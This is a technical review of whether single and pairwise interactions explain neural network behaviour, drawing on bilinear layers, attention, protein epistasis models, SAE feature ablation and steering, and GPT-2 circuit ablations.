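The MLPs in a transformer usually apply a curve to each neuron. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, point out that these curves introduce higher-order interactions. They study bilinear layers, which leave the curve out. Each output of a bilinear layer is the product of two weighted sums of the same inputs:

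g(x) = (Σ wᵢxᵢ)(Σ vⱼxⱼ) = Σ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j, including i = j. If each x is a feature that is either on (1) or off (0), then xᵢ² equals xᵢ, so the terms with i = j are single effects. All the other terms are pair effects, and nothing is left above second order. Such layers are practical as well as simple. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, language models with bilinear layers matched conventional ones given equal training time, and did slightly worse given equal data.

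One of their examples resembles the film review. In a small transformer trained on simple stories, an output feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. The weights show that it depends mainly on products of two kinds of input feature, neither of which has much effect alone: those that respond to negation, and those that would otherwise promote negative words such as "bad".

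To see how many separate products matter, Pearce and colleagues rewrite the sum over pairs as a weighted sum of squares. A single product needs two squares with opposite signs:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

The negation feature has this pattern, with one large positive weight (0.62) and one large negative weight (−0.66). Those two squares alone have a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation when it is active. Pearce and colleagues hand-picked this example, but in three language models they found that two squares gave a correlation above 0.75 for most active features. Even with all the squares, the match cannot be perfect, because an SAE sets negative activations to zero, which can add higher-order interactions.

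Attention scores are also pairwise. An attention head gives each earlier position (the key) a score that helps determine how much information the current position (the query) takes from it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the activation at each position as a sum of SAE features and multiply out the score. If the query position has features with strengths aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and the key position has features with strengths bⱼ and directions vⱼ, then

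score = Σ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ), where W = W_Qᵀ W_K.

W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices for queries and keys. Every term pairs one query feature with one key feature. The full expansion also includes a constant and an SAE error on each side. Multiplying the constant on one side by a feature on the other gives a single effect, which depends only on that feature.

Kamath and colleagues found both single and pair effects when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, a multiple-choice question. Some attention heads scored the correct option higher regardless of the query features, which is a single effect. These heads scored it even higher when query features indicated a multiple-choice question, which is a pair effect.

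In another prompt, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. In one group of heads, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the score and pairing "red" with "banana" lowered it. A second group did the reverse. To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only where these heads read the query, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

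An attention head can use several pairings of query and key features at once. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint query-key space into a few interpretable parts, and a head's score is high when the query and key features align within them.

### Why a whole network is not pairwise

Suppose one bilinear layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. If a second bilinear layer multiplies the results, its output is x₁x₂x₃x₄, a fourth-order interaction. Each further layer can double the order, so L layers allow interactions among up to 2ᴸ features. Four layers are enough to reach every possible order in a test with 16 switches.

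Attention raises the order faster. A head multiplies each score by the value, which is the information it copies from the key position, so a single head can combine three features even without counting the effect of the softmax.

The softmax removes any fixed limit because it exponentiates the scores. If three features each add 1 to a score, the result is

e^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = (1 + 1.72x₁)(1 + 1.72x₂)(1 + 1.72x₃),

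which contains every product of the three. Dividing by the total, or by an activation's length during normalisation, also creates interactions of every order. So do the gated layers common in large language models, which resemble bilinear layers but apply a curve to one of the two sums.

High-order interactions may matter little even when nothing limits the order. The table shows the variance of the exponential by order when 16 features each add the same amount to the score and each is on in half of the masks.

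| Each feature adds | Singles | Pairs | Third order and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.9% | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 28.0% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 25.9% | 57.9% |

All three rows use the same architecture, but the residual beyond pairs ranges from under 1% to more than half, so knowing the architecture is not enough to predict it.

### A transformer with a ceiling on order

A network can be designed to limit the order of the interactions it represents, as Sethi and Zhou (2025) did for proteins in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*. Their "epistatic transformer" predicts a measured property from a protein sequence. They removed the softmax, the normalisation and the MLPs, and made every layer take its values from the original amino acids instead of the previous layer's output.

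In the first layer, the query comes from one position, and the key and value both come from another, so the result involves two positions. In the second layer, the query and the key can each involve two positions, which makes four. The value adds no new position because the key already includes the one it comes from. If the value came from the previous layer, it could add a fifth. With M layers, the result can involve at most 2ᴹ positions. This limit applies to the score before the final sigmoid, which accounts for global epistasis.

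Sethi and Zhou fitted models with one, two and three layers, which allow interactions among up to two, four and eight positions, respectively. This let them compare these limits without estimating a separate coefficient for every interaction. They first tested the method on simulated data with 13 positions, where single effects accounted for 10% of the variance, single and pairwise effects together for 30%, and all effects up to fourth order for 70%. The models' R² on held-out data was slightly below these figures.

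They then applied the method to ten experimental datasets, with mutations at tens of positions or across a whole protein. These are much larger systems than the ones in which Park and colleagues found that triples added little. Single effects and a sigmoid explained more than 55% of the variance in every dataset and about 90% in several. Sethi and Zhou defined the epistatic variance as the further gain from the eighth-order model, and measured how much of it came from interactions among three or more positions:

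- For the abundance of GRB2-SH3, a small protein domain, these interactions made up nearly two thirds of the epistatic variance, or 15% of the total variance.
- For a virus shell protein (AAV2) and two fluorescent proteins, they made up between about a fifth and a third of the epistatic variance.
- In some other datasets their contribution was negligible.

Higher-order interactions mattered more for variants far from the training data. When Sethi and Zhou trained on 20% of the AAV2 variants, the R² of the single-effects model fell from about 0.8 for nearby variants to 0.4 for distant ones. Among variants that differed from the training data at more than ten positions on average, interactions of third to eighth order explained an extra 10% to 12% of the variance, while pairwise interactions added almost nothing. A test on random held-out variants would hardly show this, because few of them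 are so distant.

The journal eLife published Sethi and Zhou's paper alongside reviews of its first version. The editors called the paper's evidence "solid", but one reviewer thought the claim of "explicit control" over interaction order might be overstated. The reviewer accepted that the simulations showed the 2ᴹ pattern, but found it unclear how the order followed from the number of layers, which biological interactions the model captured, and whether a sigmoid was an adequate curve. The revised paper gives a mathematical argument for the limit on interaction order and reports that sums of several sigmoids did no better than one.

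The ceiling therefore looks sound, but it is less certain what the gains measure. A one-layer model cannot express three-way interactions, but it may also fail to learn some pairwise ones, so part of the improvement from a second layer could come from fitting pairs better. Another reviewer suggested a comparison with MoCHI, which fits pairwise terms explicitly, and this would be a good way to check.

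### Which orders ordinary networks recover

Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, tested small networks with no ceiling on interaction order, using Wu and colleagues' data on four positions in GB1. They trained the networks on 424 variants with at most two mutations, then used them to predict complete sets of 16 variants. They used a method called ORBIT to calculate the Walsh coefficients of the predictions and compared these with the coefficients of the measurements. The table gives the R² for each order, averaged over 20 training runs for the networks. An R² of zero means the predicted coefficients are no more accurate than guessing the average coefficient every time.

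| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Plain network | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Learned code for each position | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Learned code plus a curve | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Learned code that mixes pairs of positions | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All four networks recovered first- and second-order effects far better than third-order ones, and they recovered almost no fourth-order effects. This is weak evidence that networks are biased toward low-order effects, because the training data contained no variants with three or four mutations, so the networks had to extrapolate to recover any third-order effects. They may have done so partly by learning a global curve from the single and double mutants, since such a curve also produces third-order coefficients. Rahimimovassagh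 and colleagues did not separate third-order effects produced by a curve from those produced by specific interactions among three mutations.

Their results also show that a design suited to pairs need not change what a network finally learns. Mixing pairs of positions at the first stage made pair effects easier to read from the network's early activations, but did not reliably improve its final predictions. Adding layers to the plain network improved predictions more. Going from two hidden layers to three raised its third-order R² by 0.17, and going to four raised it by 0.22. The deeper networks also had more parameters, so depth may not explain the gains.

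### Why training may favour low orders

One explanation is that lower-order terms act as steps towards higher ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of d random ±1 inputs:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Both functions contain the same fourth-order term. A network learns the first in about d training steps, because z₁ gives a clear signal from the start and each term it learns makes the next input easier to find. For the second, the signal from any one of the four inputs is only about d^(−3/2) at the start of training, or 0.001 with 100 inputs, and the network has to find all four at once. This takes about d³ steps, which for 100 inputs means a million steps instead of a hundred, ignoring constant factors.

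The difficulty depends on the largest number of new inputs that the network must find together, which Abbe and colleagues call the leap. They conjecture that learning takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. In one simulation, a network learned terms of order 1, 5, 9 and 14 in turn, and the last needed a leap of only five. Training of this kind can therefore learn high-order terms, but it learns isolated ones slowly. This fits the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found when they applied ProxySPEX to language models.

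The argument assumes that the inputs are independent, that the function depends on only a few of them, and that every training step uses a fresh example. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it only for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. Words in real text are far from independent, so simpler clues may make a combination of four words easier to learn.

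Transformers have a separate difficulty with functions that depend on every input. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this with average sensitivity. For a function that is always +1 or −1, it is the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped one at a time. In Walsh terms, it is

average sensitivity = Σ |S| w_S²,

so for a function with variance 1 it equals the average order. Parity, which is the exclusive-or of all n inputs, has a sensitivity of n. A majority vote has a sensitivity of roughly √n.

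Hahn and Rofin prove that when inputs are very long, even a tiny random change to a transformer's weights changes its output by an expected squared amount of at least

average sensitivity / (2n),

minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity, the first term is ½ however long the input is. Weights that compute parity therefore occupy a very small target, and training is unlikely to find it or stay there. For a majority vote, the bound falls towards zero, which agrees with Hahn and Rofin's experiments. As they trained transformers on longer inputs, the loss became steeper around the solutions for parity but not for majority.

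The theorem assumes random ±1 inputs and a network that is wide compared with its depth. It is also a poor argument for stopping at pairs, because a five-way interaction has a sensitivity of 5, which makes the bound only 0.0025 for an input of 1,000 words. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn parities of a few inputs well, and that the difficulty with long parities disappears if the model can output intermediate results. More recent work by Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), described in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), gives the general idea some support. They extended the sensitivity measure beyond ±1 inputs and found that less sensitive models tended to be more robust and to have flatter minima.

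The most direct evidence comes from *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which measured interactions during training in networks that classify images, film reviews and 3D shapes. The switches were image patches, words or clusters of points, and the readout was the log-odds of the correct class. Before training, middle-order interactions were strongest, as they are in random noise. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones became the strongest. In the second phase, the networks gradually learned higher-order interactions, starting at about the time the gap between training and test error began to widen.

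Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating a partly trained network as a finished one with noise in its weights. They assume that the noise shrinks during training, affects each interaction independently, and has a variance that doubles with each order. Under these assumptions, they prove that the advantage of low orders shrinks as the noise falls. The predictions match the measured networks well, but Ren and colleagues took the target interactions from the finished network and fitted the noise level at each stage to the measurements. Their measurements add up the absolute sizes of Möbius coefficients above a threshold, so they cannot be converted into a residual beyond pairs.

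Sethi and Zhou's eighth-order model of a simulated protein also learned mostly single and pair effects first and the higher orders later. These late interactions were real, and learning them brought the model closer to the truth, whereas Ren and colleagues treat late, high-order interactions as probable overfitting. Both results suggest that a network's residual beyond pairs can grow during training, so researchers who measure it partway through should repeat the measurement on the final network.

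## How well pairs explain sparse autoencoder features

Ma and colleagues measured how much single effects and pairwise interactions explain in trained language models, using SAE features as the switches. The effects of the strongest features at one point in a network mostly add up, and pairwise interactions usually explain most of the remainder. The fit is worse in early layers, and much worse when the features are used to steer a model instead of being removed from it.

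### Eighteen settings in three models

The main experiments use one fairly late layer from each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. They cover six behaviours: copying a name from earlier in the prompt, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun after a short biography, recalling a fact, choosing which of two people receives something, and making a greater-than comparison. For each of 1,000 prompts per setting, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one token position and measured the readout under 384 random masks, keeping 128 masks for testing.

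Their measure is the SAE additivity residual:

SARᵣ = (variance that the best model of order r leaves unexplained) / (total variance over masks).

SAR₁ measures what single effects leave unexplained, and SAR₂ measures what is still unexplained after adding pairs. Pairs therefore explain a fraction (SAR₁ − SAR₂)/SAR₁ of what single effects leave unexplained. The published values are errors on held-out masks, so they include some fitting error. The table gives the median SAR₁ over prompts.

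| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Choosing the recipient | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Greater-than comparison | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

In most settings, adding pairwise interactions explained between 63% and 87% of the variance that single effects left unexplained. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, this reduced the unexplained variance from 2.4% to about 0.3%. Individual prompts can be much less additive than the median. On one pronoun prompt in Llama, single effects left 16.8% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 3.8%.

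Pairs did worst on the greater-than comparison in Gemma, where they recovered 28% of what single effects missed. Much of that shortfall may be fitting error. Dividing each model's error by its factor from the earlier formula (1.07 for single effects and 2.2 for pairs) gives 2.0% for single effects and 0.7% for pairs, so pairs would recover about 65%.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the models put held-out masks in the right order. The average rank correlation with the measured readouts rose from 0.978 with single effects to 0.996 with pairwise effects. A small residual limits ordering errors. If a model puts two masks in the wrong order, its errors on them must differ by at least as much as the true readouts do. Ma and colleagues use this to prove that wrongly ordered pairs of masks contribute at most a fraction SARᵣ of the squared differences between readouts. The measured contributions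 were far below that limit, at most 0.4% with single effects and less than 0.1% with pairwise effects.

Predicting the direction of a change is harder. Ma and colleagues checked whether the model correctly predicted if each held-out mask would raise or lower the readout relative to the unmodified network. Averaged over the 18 settings, the model with only single effects got the direction wrong for 9% of masks, and the pairwise model for 5%. The unmodified network is an unusual mask, with all 16 features on, and a model that fits well on average can be slightly off there. To predict whether removing a group of features will help or hurt, it is therefore better to measure the unmodified readout than to rely on the fitted one.

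### Early layers interact more

Ma and colleagues repeated the test at several depths for three of the behaviours. The table compares the earliest and latest layers they sampled.

| Model and layers | Behaviour | Singles miss, early | Pairs recover, early | Singles miss, late | Pairs recover, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, 9 and 29 | Copying | 11.2% | 58% | 1.2% | 71% |
| | Fact | 17.2% | 69% | 7.6% | 86% |
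| | Recipient | 22.6% | 56% | 7.3% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B, 8 and 24 | Copying | 17.7% | 53% | 2.0% | 79% |
| | Fact | 26.6% | 44% | 5.5% | 83% |
| | Recipient | 12.7% | 34% | 1.5% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8 and 27 | Copying | 20.0% | 54% | 25.6% | 78% |
| | Fact | 28.2% | 48% | 9.2% | 79% |
| | Recipient | 21.5% | 53% | 17.7% | 78% |

The highest figure in an early layer is for the greater-than comparison at Llama's layer 8, where single effects left 32% of the variance unexplained and adding pairs still left 10%. For facts at Mistral's layer 8, pairs left roughly 15% unexplained, or about 7% after the same correction for fitting error. These remainders are too large to ignore, so a pairwise model is a much rougher description of features in early layers.

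One likely reason is that a change in an early layer passes through more layers before the output, and each of them can combine features further. The random mixtures of the same features from the first section also became more additive with depth in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of the trend comes from the number of layers remaining rather than from better features in later layers.

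The trend does not always continue to the end of the network. In Llama, all four behaviours measured at several depths were more additive at layer 21 than at layer 8 or layer 27. For copying, single effects left 4.5% unexplained at layer 21 and 25.6% at layer 27. The main results use layer 21, so their figures for Llama are not typical of the whole model.

The trend can be even stronger in small models. For copying in GPT-2 small, single effects missed 29.8% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. Pairs recovered 34% of what single effects missed at layer 4 and 95% at layer 10.

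### SAE features against random mixtures

The low residuals might have little to do with the SAE. Perhaps any 16 directions in the same part of the activation would combine just as simply. The random mixtures test this possibility. If the original contributions are the columns of a matrix D, the mixtures are the columns of DQ, where Q is a random matrix with two properties:

QᵀQ = I and Q**1** = **1**.

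Here I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The first property makes Q a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so the mixtures span the same space as the features. The second makes the mixtures add up to the same total as the features, so switching everything on still gives the unmodified activation. Together, the two properties preserve the activation's mean and covariance over random masks. Larger average changes to the activation therefore can't explain any extra interaction among the mixtures.

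Ma and colleagues used eight sets of mixtures for each of 100 prompts per setting. The SAE features had the lower median SAR₁ in the 18 main settings and in all 33 comparisons at different depths, but the gap varied greatly. For pronouns in Mistral, single effects missed 2.4% with the features and 14.1% with the mixtures. For the greater-than comparison in the same model, the figures were 6.5% and 6.6%, and the features did better than the median mixture on only 54% of prompts.

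The features could have this advantage even if they don't combine any more simply. Suppose that only one of three features affects the readout, and that the readout is t², where t is the amount of that feature present. With SAE masks, t is either 0 or 1, so t² equals t and there is no interaction. In fact, any response to one on/off switch is a single effect, however curved the response is. Now mix the three features using a matrix Q with −1/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 everywhere else, which has both required properties. The amount of the important feature becomes

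t = −⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅔x₃,

where each x is 1 if its mixture is on and 0 if it is off. Single effects now miss 23% of the variance in t², although the network and the space are the same.

In this example, the effect of one feature is now spread over three switches, and t now ranges from −1/3 to 4/3, so some masks push the feature below zero or above its normal strength. Either change could contribute to the gap that Ma and colleagues measured. An SAE that concentrates an effect in a few features usefully shortens the explanation, but provides weaker evidence that many features with sizeable effects add up. An investigator could check this by removing the most influential feature from the set of switches and repeating the comparison.

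### Whether the features are the network's own units

A set of features can be more additive than random mixtures without being the units the network uses. If SAEs found those units, training should produce the same features each time. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). For SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run.

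This may matter less for the strongest features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the features from one run had a close match in another, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features were active more often, and masking them damaged the model's predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. Ma and colleagues chose the most active features on each prompt, so most of those features were probably stable.

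Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features were not just noise, because they occupied similar subspaces in every run, although each run divided those subspaces differently. Separately trained SAEs are therefore a more realistic alternative to the random mixtures. If two SAEs divide the same space differently and both have low residuals, we can't use a low residual to tell which set of features is the real one.

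Dictionary size also matters, because an interaction between two features in a small dictionary could become the effect of a single feature in a larger one that has a separate feature for the combination. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and Bussmann, 2025) shows that features in a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

The usual tests of SAE quality cannot settle this question. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some components at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding features that identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted editing of a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Partly random SAEs would be a stricter baseline for testing additivity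 than random mixtures, because they activate only a few features for each prompt, as fully trained SAEs do.

Good reconstruction is not evidence of additivity either. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Prompts with a higher SAR₁ tended to have more errors in the predicted direction of change (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43), while the SAE's reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with these errors (−0.11 to −0.01).

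### Combining sixteen steering directions

Researchers also use SAE features to steer a model, by adding a feature's direction to the activations whether or not the feature was already active. Ma and colleagues' MMLU-Pro test, mentioned earlier, used 16 published directions for Llama-3.1 8B that correlate with correct answers. Each acts at a different layer, from 12 to 30, with a fixed strength. They measured the model's overall accuracy on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects.

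Adding pairs to single effects reduced the unexplained variance on held-out combinations from 64% to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Even so, the pairwise model is far less accurate here than in the ablation tests.

Fitting error could account for about a quarter of the 39% of variance that pairs leave unexplained. With 512 combinations in the fit, it inflates the residual by a factor of about 1.03 for single effects and 1.37 for pairs, so the true residuals would be roughly 62% and 28%. Pairs would then recover 54% of the variance that single effects miss, instead of the uncorrected 39%, but would still leave more than a quarter of the total unexplained.

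Several differences from the ablation tests could explain this. Steering can push activations outside their normal range, where the network's response may be more curved. A direction added at layer 12 also changes the activations that all later directions act on. Using accuracy as the measure can also create interactions, as in the earlier examples. Measuring the logit of the correct answer for the same combinations would show how much of the result comes from using accuracy.

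The number of directions also matters. In a smaller experiment, single effects left 26% of the variance unexplained with 6 directions, 66% with 10, 78% with 16 and 79% with 20. These figures are uncertain, since the main experiment gave 64% for 16 directions, but they suggest that a good prediction for a few directions may not hold for many.

Combined steering also causes problems with vectors that are not SAE features. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested several ways to steer a model towards more than one trait at a time. With every method, the traits became weaker as more were combined, and with four traits most methods had either no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. The experiment did not separate pairwise from higher-order interactions, but purely additive effects would not have disappeared as traits were added.

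### Putting interactions into the decoder

The modified SAE in *PolySAE* adds pair and triple terms to the usual sum of features when it rebuilds an activation:

activation ≈ b + Σ aᵢzᵢ + λ₂ Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + λ₃ Σ gᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ,

where each z is the strength of a feature, b is a constant, and aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼₖ are directions for single features, pairs and triples. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall weight of the pair and triple terms.

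With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. The decoder instead combines the feature strengths into weighted sums (64 for GPT-2), squares and cubes each sum, and converts the results back into directions. Squaring a sum produces the product of every pair of its members, so 64 squares can represent a very large number of pairs. For GPT-2, this adds only about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

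The extra terms did not improve reconstruction. Across 12 combinations of model and SAE type, the error was slightly higher than for an ordinary SAE in seven, lower in three and the same in two. The individual features did improve. When a classifier used one feature to recognise a topic, language or sentiment, its score rose by an average of 8 points out of 100. The gain was about 3 points in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested. Perhaps a feature can represent a simpler concept when the extra terms represent that concept's combinations with others.

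The evidence about the interactions themselves is weaker. Of roughly 50 million candidate pairs, about 292,000 had a learned interaction of noticeable strength. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of these and gave 12% a score above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two features suggest together. Scores for randomly chosen pairs would help show how many of these matches are due to chance.

A steering test also gives only limited evidence about interactions. Adding the modified SAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline, whereas the same test with an ordinary SAE produced the Trans Mountain pipeline. The modified SAE made the intended word more likely than the ordinary one did for 21 of 27 such concepts. But the experimenters added only the two single-feature directions, not the direction for their product, so the result is evidence that the modified SAE's single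 directions are better, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the products. The tests also don't show whether the triple terms add anything to the pairs.

### Feature triplets in a single-cell model

Few experiments ablate chosen sets of three features and measure every subset. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did so in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Each of eight triplets contained one SAE feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, usually with related biological functions. Kendiukhov measured how ablating them changed features at layer 17 in 200 cells, using a standardised effect size d, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

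R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

R is 1 if the effects add. It averaged about 0.75 for the pairs within the triplets and 0.59 for triplets with related functions, which Kendiukhov interprets as redundancy that increases with interaction order. Joint effects exceeded the sum of the separate effects in 0.14% of cases.

Overlap between pairs can explain the drop from 0.75 to 0.59 without any third-order redundancy. Suppose the three separate effects have the same sign and add up to S. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so the three pair effects add up to 0.75 × 2S = 1.5S. A pairwise model predicts the joint effect of all three by adding the pair effects and subtracting the single ones, which gives 1.5S − S = 0.5S. The measured effect was 0.59S, so the prediction is reasonably close but somewhat too low. On these averages, the third-order interaction is about +0.09S, which partly offsets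 the total overlap between pairs of −0.5S.

"Redundancy" may also be the wrong word. If two features were backups for each other, ablating either one would do little and ablating both would do a lot, so R would be above 1. We would expect an R below 1 if the features work in sequence. In Bateson's peas, for example, losing either enzyme makes the flower white, and losing both makes it no whiter. If a later feature requires all three earlier ones, removing any one of them has the full effect, so R is 1/3. The low ratios are therefore compatible with joint requirements, although Kendiukhov concludes that the model has no such logic gates among these features.

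The activation scale could also produce low ratios. An SAE feature's activation cannot fall below zero, so once one ablation has brought a layer 17 feature close to zero, further ablations can hardly reduce it. The one triplet that combined features from different biological functions had an R of 0.56, about as low as the others. This suggests a general cause such as saturation, though a single triplet is weak evidence.

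### What sixteen features leave out

The evidence that pairs are usually enough for SAE features comes mainly from small models, short prompts and readouts of a single next token. It also covers only the most active features, and adding more of them increases interaction. In Gemma-3 1B, raising the number of features from 6 to 20 increased SAR₁ from 4.6% to 8.7% for the greater-than comparison and from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying. The test could also leave out a weakly active feature that strongly affects the others, because a feature's activation doesn't measure its importance.

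A pairwise model can also have a low residual when the chosen features explain little of the behaviour, because the residual is a share of the variance that switching those features produces, which may be small. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied SAE features for particular names in GPT-2, at the last position of prompts about who receives something. Removing a name's feature lowered that name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where it was the correct answer. Yet GPT-2 still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen such features removed together, because other parts of the network also support the answer. A pairwise model could describe the effects of these fifteen features perfectly and still explain little about why GPT-2 answers correctly.

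Some of those other parts are at earlier positions in the prompt, which a test at the last position holds constant. This can make pair effects, including the products of query and key features in attention scores, look like single effects, as in a protein library with fixed positions. The masks would have to switch features at both positions to detect these interactions.

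## How well pairs explain attention heads and neurons

Even with fifteen name features removed, GPT-2 could still choose the right name because other parts of the network supported the same answer. The attention heads that perform this task are also redundant, so tests that remove only one or two heads at a time can miss heads that matter.

### The circuit that chooses a name

In the earlier example, GPT-2 small should complete "Alice gave a book to" with the indirect object, "Bob", so the readout is the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2023 and included 26 of the model's 144 heads in the circuit.

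| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record which word came before each word |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has appeared twice |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the other name to the output |
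| Negative name movers | 2 | Push down names that other heads are copying |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Support the answer when the name movers are missing |

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced how heads feed one another on 100 prompts without removing any components. For each connection they checked, the expected group of heads appeared among the inputs in at least 95% of traces. They caution that a component can contribute a lot to an answer without being necessary for it.

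The name movers illustrate this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt where all the names were different. Doing this to one name mover at a time lowered the readout by 0.29 logits for one head and 0.38 for another, and raised it by 0.47 for the third. Judged by these tests alone, the heads that write the answer seem to do very little. (All the figures in this section come from removing components, not restoring them.)

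### Expanding a group ablation

To relate single removals to group removals, Vaidyanathan and colleagues expand the effect of ablating a group into separate terms. Let D be the drop in the readout when the experimenter ablates the heads in brackets. For three heads,

D(A,B,C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C).

Each pair term measures how far the pair departs from additivity, I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B), and the triple term is what remains after subtracting the single and pair terms. A larger group has one term for every non-empty subset, so 26 heads have about 67 million terms. These terms are the reference-based coefficients from earlier, with the intact network as the reference state and the sign reversed because D measures a drop.

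A positive pair term means removing one head makes the other's removal more damaging, or less helpful. A negative term means the opposite. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the pair terms between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. This makes sense for heads that work in sequence, because an S-inhibition head has less to pass on when the heads that supply it are removed.

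The sign of an interaction does not identify its mechanism. The eight pair terms between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers were all positive, but not because the two groups back each other up. Removing one negative name mover raises the readout by 1.25 logits in the intact network, but by only 0.62 when a certain S-inhibition head has already been removed.

If the 26 heads did not interact, ablating the whole circuit would lower the readout by 5.66 logits, the sum of their published individual drops. The measured drop was 4.75, so all the interactions together come to −0.91. The 44 pair terms above add up to −0.87, close to that total, but this is weak evidence for a pairwise model because the sum leaves out 281 other pairs and every higher-order term. The omitted terms include large interactions of individual backup heads with the name movers, which come to about +1.06, so other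 omitted terms must cancel them.

Ablating more heads can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads, the readout fell by 3.68 logits, compared with 4.75 when they ablated only the circuit. Ablating all the heads also did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the readout by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. Ablating them after the circuit has been ablated raises the readout by 1.08, so they were then shifting the readout towards the wrong name. Researchers often judge a circuit by ablating everything outside it, but that test measures only the effect these other heads have while the circuit is intact.

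### Backup heads and double knockouts

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating all three name movers together and looking for heads that then affected the answer. They chose the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they called arbitrary. The table shows how much the readout drops when each backup head is removed, based on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements. A negative drop means the readout rises.

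| Backup head (layer and number) | Drop with name movers present | Drop with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | +0.10 |

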